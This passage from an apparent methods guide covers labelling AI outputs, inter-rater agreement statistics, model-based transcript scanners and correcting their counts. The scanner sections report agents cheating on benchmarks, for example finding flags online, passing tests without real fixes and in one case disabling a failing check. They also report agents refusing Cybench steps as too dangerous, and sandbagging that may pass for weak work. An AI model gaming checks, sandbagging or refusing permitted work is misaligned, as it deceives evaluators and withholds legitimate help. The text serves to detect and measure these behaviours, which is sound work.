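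Kappa is unstable when there are few positive cases. With 100 double-labelled conversations in the same proportions, both reviewers would flag one conversation, and each would flag one more that the other didn't. If B had also flagged A's extra case, kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.80, and if B had missed the shared one, it would fall to −0.01. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less between samples, but that isn't much help because AC1 measures the wrong thing. It would be better to double-label more of the outputs that either reviewer or a scanner has flagged, and to weight them as in any stratified sample.

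The manual of GATE, a software toolkit for analysing text, suggests reporting positive and negative agreement alongside kappa. Printing the four underlying counts is even simpler and lets readers calculate any measure they prefer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and alpha together for this reason. A team should choose its main measure before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

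### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. Social scientists who use Krippendorff's alpha are commonly stricter. They ask for at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

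No single cut-off suits every purpose, because different patterns of disagreement can produce the same coefficient. The two reviewers' 98% agreement is rated "moderate" or "almost perfect" depending on how common the behaviour is. The physicians who graded HealthBench agreed on 77.5% of cases and marked 77% as met, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, or "fair". That might be good enough for comparing two models over thousands of answers but not for deciding whether one answer was dangerous. The scale should not be applied to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns, because AC1 values tend to be higher on skewed data.

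A single coefficient for a whole project can also hide where annotators disagree most. In a later chapter on the subject, Artstein recommends using agreement to explore the data, not just to accept or reject a set of labels. In the chatbot project, the team could calculate agreement separately for medication questions and mental health questions. A low value in one group would suggest which rule to rewrite.

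High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Two reviewers who both believe an outdated dose is safe will agree on every answer that recommends it, and so will two who follow the same mistaken rule in the codebook. But when two people give different yes-or-no labels and there is one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. For the HealthBench physicians, that minimum is 11%. The actual error rate could be higher, because both could be wrong in cases where they agree.

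### How BiasTrace used agreement

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used agreement to guide both how they worded labels and which ones they kept. They studied reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer, from questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. To learn which habits of reasoning preceded biased answers, they wrote yes-or-no labels for habits such as making assumptions about a group or overthinking.

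Two of the researchers first labelled 12 traces. Their kappa was 0.80 for group assumptions but 0.25 for acknowledging bias and 0.00 for reflecting on the purpose of the question. They rewrote the instructions and examples, and changed the definition of overthinking to include returning to the same answer options more than three times. Every kappa they could calculate then rose to 1.00, except the one for overthinking, which reached 0.82. But they measured the improvement on the same 12 traces they had used to revise the rules. A fair test needs new traces, because people who have just settled their disagreements about an item will naturally agree on it.

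Two people independently labelled 100 traces and reported strong agreement with each other. Their labels became the reference for a language model that was to label about 251,000 traces. Ramineni and colleagues dropped two label types because the model's kappa against the human labels was only 0.18 for "missing logic" and 0.07 for "unresolved". The model's labels for "unresolved" matched the reference on 77% of traces, so the researchers might have kept that label type if they had measured only raw agreement.

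Their cut-off was 0.3, and the label for outside knowledge about the topic was kept with a kappa of 0.30. They called this "moderate", although on the Landis and Koch scale it is "fair". Dropping unreliable labels is sensible if the alternative is to publish counts that mean little, but it also leaves out any habit that is hard to recognise, whether or not it matters. A team that needs such a label could keep it for a smaller sample and have people do all the labelling.

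### Majority votes and adjudication

Once several people have labelled an output, the team usually needs one label for it. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The gain over a single reviewer is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, and zero if they always do.

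A majority vote works badly for problems that most reviewers miss. Suppose three reviewers each independently notice 40% of subtly harmful answers. A majority vote would catch only 35% of them, fewer than a single reviewer would. Counting an answer as harmful if anyone flagged it would catch 78%, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the any-flag rule flags 14% of them and the majority vote only 0.7%. The any-flag rule is therefore better for finding cases that someone will check again, and the majority vote is often better for a final label.

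Adjudication can correct the majority's label when most reviewers overlooked something. Dubois and colleagues also list the Delphi method, in which reviewers label separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Because the answers are usually anonymous, a senior or confident reviewer has less influence than in a meeting.

### Estimating each reviewer's errors

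A majority vote gives a careful reviewer and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each reviewer is without knowing the correct labels. It starts from provisional labels, uses them to estimate each reviewer's error rates, then uses those rates to revise the labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

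Suppose reviewers A, B and C each labelled the same 100 conversations as harmful or not. Fleiss' kappa is only 0.34, mainly because B and C each often flag conversations that no other reviewer flags.

| Who flagged it | Conversations | Majority vote | Chance it is harmful after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 13 | Harmful | 99% |
| A and one other | 4 (2 with B, 2 with C) | Harmful | 83% |
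| B and C, not A | 3 | Harmful | 44% |
| A alone | 2 | Not harmful | 12% |
| B or C alone | 32 (16 each) | Not harmful | 2% |
| Nobody | 46 | Not harmful | 0.1% |

By majority vote, 20 conversations are provisionally labeled harmful and 80 not harmful. Measured against these labels, A caught 17 of the 20 (85%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 80 (2.5%). B and C each caught 18 of the 20 (90%) but wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 (20%).

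Next comes a new estimate for each pattern of labels. Take the three conversations that B and C flagged and A did not. If a conversation is harmful, A must have missed it and the other two caught it. Multiplying by the 20% of conversations that are provisionally harmful gives

0.20 × 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0243

If it is harmless, A was right and the other two both raised a false alarm:

0.80 × 0.975 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0312

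The chance that it is harmful is therefore 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0312) = 44%. The majority called these three conversations harmful, but after one round the method rates them as slightly more likely to be harmless, because B and C raise so many false alarms that they will sometimes both flag the same harmless conversation.

In the second round, the method recalculates the error rates, counting each of the three conversations as 0.44 of a harmful one. A's apparent misses now count for less, so A's estimated catch rate rises to 89%, and the chance that each of the three is harmful falls to 29%. By the fifth round, that chance is 12%.

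The method assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently given the true label, which often isn't the case. B and C might both know that a certain drug is dangerous in pregnancy while A doesn't, and the method would then gradually move away from the right answer. It would make the opposite mistake if B and C, but not A, had learned the same wrong rule, and B and C had flagged few conversations apart from those they shared. The error rates are also rough, since A's 85% is based on only 20 conversations. With three reviewers and three disputed conversations, having someone reread the disputed ones would be quicker and safer. The method is more useful when many reviewers have each labelled hundreds of outputs and nobody can adjudicate all the disputes.

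### Disagreement as error or as judgement

All these ways of combining labels assume that each output has one correct label. That is plainly true for many labels, such as whether an agent deleted a file. If two reviewers disagree about that, at least one of them has misread the transcript. Clearer rules and training can reduce this kind of disagreement.

It is less obvious that conflicting labels should be combined into one when the labels are judgments such as "offensive" or "unsafe". Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *DICES Dataset* that people's backgrounds shape what they consider safe, and that a single label hides these differences. They cite a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from raters in neither group. Most datasets have only three to five labels per conversation, which is too few to study these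 differences, so the researchers collected far more.

DICES-350, the smaller of the two datasets, has 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's label for the conversation was "unsafe." The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. The larger dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

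Of the 36,400 remaining ratings in DICES-350, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts, who write safety guidelines for a living, probably apply a stricter standard. Careless raters are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, since random mistakes largely cancel out in a vote of 104 people.

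The size of the panel affects even a simple vote. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of a five-person panel would still call it unsafe 32% of the time, so the "correct" label would depend heavily on who was on the panel. With 104 raters, the team can report the 40% itself, with a margin of error of about 9 points. But collecting 104 ratings for each of 350 conversations means 36,400 ratings, which take around 1,200 hours at the median of two minutes each. Few auditors could spend that much time.

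The evidence about particular groups is weaker. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure, but White raters did by two simpler measures. Because the ranking changes with the measure and each of these groups had roughly 20 to 25 people, it would be unwise to conclude much about either.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences from rater error or badly designed questions. The scoring rule makes this harder because a "yes" to any of 16 questions marks a conversation as unsafe. A rater who accidentally ticked "yes" on 1% of questions would therefore call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Removing raters who gave every conversation the same label could also discard a few people who really found them all acceptable.

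If reviewers relabel part of the set later and often contradict their earlier labels, much of the disagreement is noise. If each reviewer is consistent but they still differ from one another, they are probably applying different standards. When the question is whether a chatbot broke its developer's policy, the developer can resolve the difference by clarifying the policy in the codebook. When the question is whether users find an answer acceptable, no rule can make one group's view the right one, so it is more honest to report the share of each group that objected.

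## Letting a model label outputs and checking it against people

Even a large annotation project covers only a few thousand outputs. A team can give its codebook to a language model to label the rest, and use people's labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Building a scanner

A scanner of this kind is a set of instructions that a program sends to the model along with each transcript. The team starts with a question that someone could answer by reading a transcript. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad, but "Did the agent refuse the task?" is narrow enough. The instructions then give the codebook's definitions and examples. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, models did best with concrete examples of both the behaviour CAISI was looking for and behaviour that did not count.

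A transcript often lacks facts needed to label it. CAISI's models had difficulty determining whether an agent had passed its task, so CAISI added the score to the instructions. The models also raised false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where designers hide the flag in many different ways. CAISI reports that giving the models the intended solution for comparison made them much more reliable, but it gives no figures.

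Models can overlook things in the middle of a long text, so Dubois and colleagues suggest dividing long transcripts or giving the model only certain messages. How far to divide them depends on the question. A missing program shows up in a single tool result, so a scanner can read tool results one at a time. But if an agent refuses in message 3 and starts work in message 7, a scanner that receives only the first five messages will wrongly label the agent as never having tried.

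The model should write its explanation before its label and cite by number the messages that support the label. Models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, and the message numbers let a person check this in seconds. A fixed answer format, such as a true-or-false field and a category from a list, lets the program reject an unusable answer and try again. Including "other" in the list may reveal failures that nobody found in the first reading. When models score on a numerical scale, their scores sometimes cluster at a few values.

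Two failures are specific to models. A model used as a scanner may start solving the task in the transcript instead of labelling the transcript, or it may refuse to assess the material. Dubois and colleagues recommend telling the model explicitly that its job is to grade a transcript, and marking clearly where the transcript begins and ends. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a free tool for running such scanners on thousands of transcripts at once and describes it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

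### Checking the scanner against people

Dubois and colleagues run the scanner first, then draw the validation set from its results, sampling outputs from every class it assigned. Suppose a scanner for cheating goes through 5,000 agent transcripts and flags 100. Reviewers who can't see the scanner's answers read those 100, mixed with 300 random transcripts from the 4,900 unflagged ones. They find cheating in 80 of the flagged transcripts, so the scanner's precision is 80%.

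Recall is harder to establish. Suppose the reviewers find no cheating in the 300 unflagged transcripts. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 4,900, or 49 transcripts, could contain it. In that worst case, the scanner would have caught 80 of 129 cases, a recall of 62%. To show that recall is at least 89%, the reviewers would have to read about 1,500 unflagged transcripts without finding a case, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes each.

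For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest that people first read the transcripts flagged by a broader scanner, such as CAISI's search for any use of the internet. This turns up more missed cases per hour of reading. But a search for internet use can't find cheating that didn't involve the internet, so the team still needs to read some random transcripts.

The final check, like a fair test of agreement between people, needs transcripts that the team did not use to improve the instructions. The team also has to repeat the check whenever it switches to another model, because models respond differently to the same instructions. CAISI stores its reviewers' labels, so it can repeat the check on the same transcripts with hardly any extra reading.

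Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, show how a scanner can pass a test and then do badly on the full data. They had GPT-4o label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects were doing well. The model looked for six kinds of reason, such as the involvement of a project's mentors. In testing, it scored between 0.74 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

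F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the researchers then checked 60 of the model's positive labels for each kind of reason, drawn from the full set of emails. Between 8% and 54% were wrong, depending on the kind of reason. For instance, the model had counted emails that merely mentioned a mentor. The researchers had chosen test emails with an unusually large share of positive cases, which probably explains part of the problem, since precision falls when positives become rarer.

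They reduced the errors by sending each positive label back to the same model, with the email, its earlier reasoning and a description of the mistakes people had found. F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25, and the two worst categories improved from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79. The second pass covers only the positives, so it takes little compute but can't recover anything the first pass missed.

### The refusal scanner

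Dubois and colleagues built their own scanner after agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Some agents had refused steps as too dangerous. The team's keyword search found only some of these refusals because their wording varies between models, especially across generations.

The team therefore wrote the four categories of refusal mentioned earlier. An agent that refuses at first but then makes meaningful progress gets "partial refusal", while one that keeps refusing and never attempts the task gets "critical refusal". The scanner had to read whole transcripts to tell these apart, because if it had stopped at the first refusal, it would have labeled every partial refusal as critical. The team tried the scanner on 10 transcripts, then 10 more, and rewrote its instructions after seeing it continue the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript.

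One researcher labelled the validation set, because refusal is fairly objective. The reported scores on 400 samples are an F1 of 0.998 for refusal versus no refusal and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the result to Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set as a quarter of the data, but a quarter of the 1,247 transcripts in the database would be about 312, not 400.

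If the score refers to the refusals among all 400 samples, it corresponds to one mistake, and at least 200 of the samples must have been refusals. That is an excellent result for data with so many refusals, but precision could be lower where refusals are rarer. Suppose 250 samples were refusals and the scanner raised no false alarms on the other 150. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, it would raise about 99 false alarms in 5,000 transcripts with 50 refusals, and only about a third of its flags would be right.

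The score is also for an earlier version of the scanner. After the validation, the team extended its definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up, and ran the scanner on the same set again. They say the change helped with borderline cases but give no new score. A fair score would need new transcripts. A second reviewer would also help, because people may disagree about what counts as "meaningful progress" even if they agree about open refusals.

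### CAISI's search for cheating

Cheating is harder to define than refusal. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, so that solving it no longer shows the intended skill. For example, an agent might look up the answer online or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the work.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search in which three models read each transcript, along with its score, the intended solution and a codebook written for the benchmark. For each kind of cheating they found, the models gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. They could also mark that the cheating had solved the task.

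CAISI reported cases where the models' average confidence was at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistake, but it can also discard a case that only one model recognised, since confidences of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7. During development, CAISI read the transcripts on which the models disagreed and clarified the rules behind the disagreements.

People then checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it.

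| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Some of these shares are based on small counts. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful cases by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each ran 498 tasks once, o3 read newer code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks without a real fix. In one of those five, it disabled the failing check.

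The shares are lower bounds. CAISI says the scanner may have missed some cases and gives no estimate of its recall. Few of the reported cases are likely to be false, because people confirmed each success. The results also cannot be used to rank the models, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied between benchmarks.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. CAISI checked 14 models for attempts to guess Cybench flags. All of them tried at least once, and none succeeded. A codebook that counted attempts would therefore give a much higher rate of cheating than one that counted only successes.

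CAISI's instructions to the agents caused some of the false alarms. On CVE-Bench, agents were not supposed to look up additional information about a vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software's source code. After CAISI put clearer rules in the agents' prompts, its scanner raised fewer false alarms.

Reviewers could measure a scanner's recall on tasks that have no honest solution. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in most cases. An agent that passes an impossible task must have cheated, so reviewers could check how many of the passing runs the scanner misses. This method might overstate the scanner's recall on ordinary tasks, where cheating may be less blatant.

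### Errors that favour some outputs over others

The known weaknesses of model labelling affect some kinds of output more than others. This is worse than having the same error rate on every kind of output, which would be fairly easy to manage.

Length is one source of bias in a model's labels. If a scanner overlooks more in long transcripts, an agent that works for longer will seem to misbehave less. Dubois and colleagues list how quickly reliability falls with length as an open question, so a team should compare its scanner's recall on short and long transcripts in the validation set. Models that grade quality can also prefer longer answers, whether or not those answers are better.

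Models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers in 10% of conversations, and a scanner from the same family as the first catches 80% of the first's harmful answers and 90% of the second's. Leaving false alarms aside, it would report rates of 8% for the first chatbot and 9% for the second, even though the true rates are equal. These biases vary between datasets, and Dubois and colleagues advise measuring them on the data at hand. In this example, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 80% and 90% recall, reviewers would need about 200 harmful answers from each chatbot, which means reading roughly 2,000 random conversations from each.

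A scanner can also make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. If both learned the same outdated drug dose, the scanner will accept an answer that recommends it. Adding more models helps only if they don't share the mistake. A better safeguard is to give the scanner the correct dose, as CAISI did when it supplied the intended solutions.

### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a language model's labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions in social science. One question was whether Conservative party manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers answered it with reference labels, mostly from people, and again with a language model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the reference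 labels showed none, missed a difference they did show, or reversed its direction. They did this for 2,361 comparisons from 37 labelling tasks, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task.

The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the most capable models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to comparisons with and without a difference in the reference labels. Random guessing would be wrong 62.5% of the time on the same measure if half the guesses were "no difference" and the rest were split evenly between the two directions, so the smallest models did only a little better than chance.

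No way of writing prompts reliably prevented this. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for how accurately the model labelled it. But someone who tried many models and prompts could often get the result they wanted by keeping only the most convenient one. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases where the reference labels showed none, and at least one reversed the difference in 68.3% of cases where they showed one.

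Each task had between 90 and 126 combinations of model and prompt, so these last two figures describe what someone determined to cheat could do, not the risk to an honest researcher. But a reader couldn't easily tell from the published result whether the researcher had cheated. Evaluators can protect themselves by choosing the model and prompt before they see the results and by reporting every combination they tried. These precautions matter as much when auditors compare the failure rates of two chatbots as when researchers compare manifestos.

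The 31% is a rough guide for other settings. GPT-4o was among the most capable models tested, and newer ones may do better. The measure is also strict near the usual significance threshold. If a result has p = 0.06 with the reference labels and p = 0.04 with the model's labels, it counts as an error, although the evidence is nearly the same. This helps explain why the error rate approached 70% for results close to the threshold. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the labelling was probably easier than usual.

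Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 will miss many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

### When a model can replace a reviewer

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* checks whether a model is good enough to replace a person by comparing it with each human reviewer in turn. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 outputs. The test sets aside one reviewer, A, and checks for each output whether A or the model agrees better with the remaining reviewers. An F1 score doesn't show whether the model is good enough, because people who disagree with each other wouldn't get a perfect score either.

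Suppose that in 100 conversations, the model agrees with reviewers B and C better than reviewer A does in 8, A agrees with them better in 12, and the two tie in 80. Counting ties for both, the model is at least as good as A in 88 conversations and A is at least as good as the model in 92, so the model is 4 percentage points behind. The test gives the model an allowance because its labels are cheaper, and uses a t-test to check whether the true gap is smaller than that allowance. The procedure then repeats the comparison for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers, which here means two of the three.

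The suggested allowance is 20 points if the reviewers are experts, 15 if they are trained annotators and 10 if they are crowd workers. In the example, the model would succeed against A with an allowance of 20 points but fail with 10. The same labels could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, because the allowance is larger for experts, who cost more. This makes sense for a team trying to save money, but an auditor looking for dangerous medical advice should choose a much smaller allowance, because the harm from a missed case may far outweigh the money saved on experts.

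The original experiments used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but success varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need the same people to label every output. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the test allows disagreement, which is one minus alpha, to rise by a tenth. If the people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The model passes if the test can rule out a larger fall with 95% confidence. About 100 outputs are often enough for this.

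The study tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. This rose to 95, or 47%, when a combination counted as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods worked. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because each extra method gives a model another chance to pass by luck.

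Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. For loneliness, alpha among the human labelers was 0.90, and replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. This is good evidence that a capable model can't necessarily label what people find easy.

One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This supports the test for labels with a right answer, though it is only one dataset.

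The test is less meaningful when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority while ignoring a smaller group with a different view. If that group's opinion matters, as it may for offensive content, the team can run the test on each group separately.

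### Who checks the checker?

People have to check the labeling model because it makes mistakes, but people make mistakes too, so presumably someone should check them as well. A second model used to check the first would also need checking, so the process seems endless.

The usual reply is that the last check can be imperfect, as long as its errors are small and roughly known. Suppose the scanner and the reviewers give different labels to 4% of a random sample that nobody used for tuning, and the reviewers are wrong on at most 3%. Sampling error aside, the scanner is wrong on at most 7%, because each of its mistakes is either a disagreement with the reviewers or a mistake they share. People can establish this by reading a few hundred outputs, even if the scanner labels millions.

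An overall error limit of 7% is useless for rare behaviour, though. If 1% of runs involve cheating, a scanner that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time. The team then needs separate limits for flagged and unflagged outputs, as in the example with 5,000 transcripts. The limit on missed cases will often be disappointingly wide.

The reply also depends on knowing how often the reviewers are wrong. For some labels, facts outside the transcript can settle this. For example, a team can look at the disk to see whether an agent deleted a file, and no further check is needed. The reviewers' error rate is much harder to establish when they and the scanner tend to make the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a shared bias limits every test based on human labels, because it looks like agreement. Subtle sandbagging is a difficult case because reviewers may be unable to recognise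 it. METR warned that in its MALT dataset, such sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model.

For judgements such as whether an answer is offensive, there may be no fact to check beyond the reviewers' own opinions. A held-out sample can then show only that the scanner applies the reviewers' standard about as well as another reviewer would. That is enough for an audit if the auditor reports whose standard was used.

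## Correcting a model's counts with a small set of human labels

Once people have labelled a sample of the outputs a scanner searched, a team can use the errors they found to correct the scanner's count. Suppose a scanner searches 10,000 chatbot conversations for harmful answers and flags 400 of them, or 4%. That figure is far from the true rate, even though the scanner seems fairly accurate, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

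### Why the raw count is too high

With this recall and specificity, a count of 400 flags implies roughly the following table.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 205 | 195 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 9,549 | 9,600 |
| Total | 256 | 9,744 | 10,000 |

The true rate is about 2.6%, so the raw count overstates it by more than half. The scanner wrongly flags only 2% of harmless conversations, but harmless conversations are so common that false alarms outnumber misses by nearly four to one. Scanning more conversations would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. The ordinary 95% interval for 400 flags in 10,000 runs from 3.6% to 4.4%, and with a million conversations it would tighten around 4%.

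The size and direction of the error depend on how common harmful answers are. If 9.1% of conversations were harmful, this scanner's misses and false alarms would cancel out. The raw count is too high below that rate and too low above it. At a true rate of 1%, the scanner would flag 2.8% of conversations, and it would still flag 2% if none were harmful.

### Working back from recall and specificity

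In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their correction starts from the general relation for the share flagged, which here gives

0.04 = 0.80 × prevalence + 0.02 × (1 − prevalence)

The right-hand side equals 0.02 + 0.78 × prevalence, so the prevalence is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. In general,

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

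The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if nothing were harmful. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for one that guesses at random.

For rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends heavily on the scanner's specificity. It would be 1.3% if the specificity were 97%, and 3.8% if it were 99%. Recall matters less: lowering it by ten points only changes the corrected rate to 2.9%, and raising it by ten points changes the rate to 2.3%. If the scanner had flagged fewer than 2% of conversations, the formula would give a negative rate, meaning that the assumed specificity was too low or the flagged share was low by chance.

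The team has to estimate both error rates from human labels. A random 500 conversations would contain about 13 harmful ones, so the standard error of the recall would be about 11 points. For the specificity, measured on the other 487, it would be 0.6 points. Together with the small uncertainty in the flagged share, these give the corrected rate a standard error of 0.91 points. But the team could also ignore the scanner and simply count the harmful conversations among the 500, which gives

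√(0.0256 × 0.9744 / 500) = 0.71 points

With these labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than not using the scanner at all. With few labels, it can even be worse than the raw count. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists found this out long ago. In the example, 100 random labels would give the corrected rate a standard error of roughly 2.0 points, while the raw count is off by 1.4. The correction is more useful when someone has already measured the scanner's error rates on thousands of outputs and those rates still apply.

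### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't estimate recall or specificity. It takes the scanner's average and subtracts the scanner's average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = share flagged in the rest − (share flagged in the sample − share harmful in the sample)

Suppose reviewers label a random 500 of the 10,000 conversations and find 15 harmful ones, or 3.0%. The scanner had flagged 24 of the 500, or 4.8%, so its rate in the sample was 1.8 percentage points too high. It flagged about 4.0% of the other 9,500, so the estimated harmful rate is 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2%. The method gives the right answer on average, however bad the scanner is, because the scanner's error in a random sample is on average the same as its error in the rest.

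The estimate can still be imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which for yes-or-no labels comes to

f(1 − f)/n + (e − d²)/m

where *f* is the share flagged, *n* the number of outputs without human labels, *m* the number with them, *e* the share of outputs that the scanner gets wrong, and *d* the gap between the flagged share and the true rate. In the example this is 0.0384/9,500 + 0.0244/500, a standard error of 0.73 points. That is slightly worse than the 0.71 from the human labels alone.

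PPI does so badly here because the scanner's errors are about as common as harmful conversations, at 2.46% and 2.56% of the total. About four-fifths of the errors are false alarms. PPI replaces the random variation in the sample's number of harmful conversations with the variation in its number of scanner errors. The two are nearly equal, so there is almost nothing to gain, and the uncertainty in the flagged share cancels that small gain. If half of the conversations were harmful, the same scanner would be wrong on only 11% of all conversations, and PPI would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.5. PPI would also work well at the original rate if the scanner's specificity were 99.8%, with a standard error of 0.41 points.

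A later version, PPI++, gives the scanner less weight when its labels are less informative:

estimate = share harmful in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the rest − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the scanner. For yes-or-no labels, the best value is close to the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Here that is 51.3% − 0.5%, or about 0.51, and the uncertainty in the flagged share lowers it to 0.48.

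The sample of 500 shows why this is better. Its share of flagged conversations happened to be 0.8 points higher than in the rest. Plain PPI subtracts all 0.8 points from the reviewers' 3.0%, as if every extra flagged conversation were harmful. But only about half of flagged conversations are harmful, so PPI++ subtracts about 0.4 points, which gives 2.6%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.56 points, and matching it with human labels alone would take about 800 labels.

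Scanning more conversations would hardly improve this. Even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error to 0.55, because the remaining error comes from having only 500 human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar limit for a measure of search quality, the share of the top four results that are relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 judged queries per human-labelled one.

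These figures are less reliable than they look. The full version of *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) also includes a table in which the standard error is 3.45 with 300 judged queries, 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000. More judged queries shouldn't make a properly tuned estimate worse. The paper's plots of sampling distributions use 50 simulated samples, and if the table does too, each standard error is uncertain by about 10%. The method helped Amazon choose between three versions of a search system with 100 human-labelled queries, and the same version later performed best in a live test with customers.

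### Sampling by flag

So far the reviewers have labelled a random sample in which only about 20 of the 500 conversations were flagged. The team already knows which conversations the scanner flagged, so it can treat flagged and unflagged ones as two strata and choose how many of each to read. The estimate is then

0.04 × (share harmful among flagged) + 0.96 × (share harmful among unflagged)

If reviewers read 250 from each group, they should find about 128 harmful conversations among the flagged and one or two among the unflagged. The standard error is

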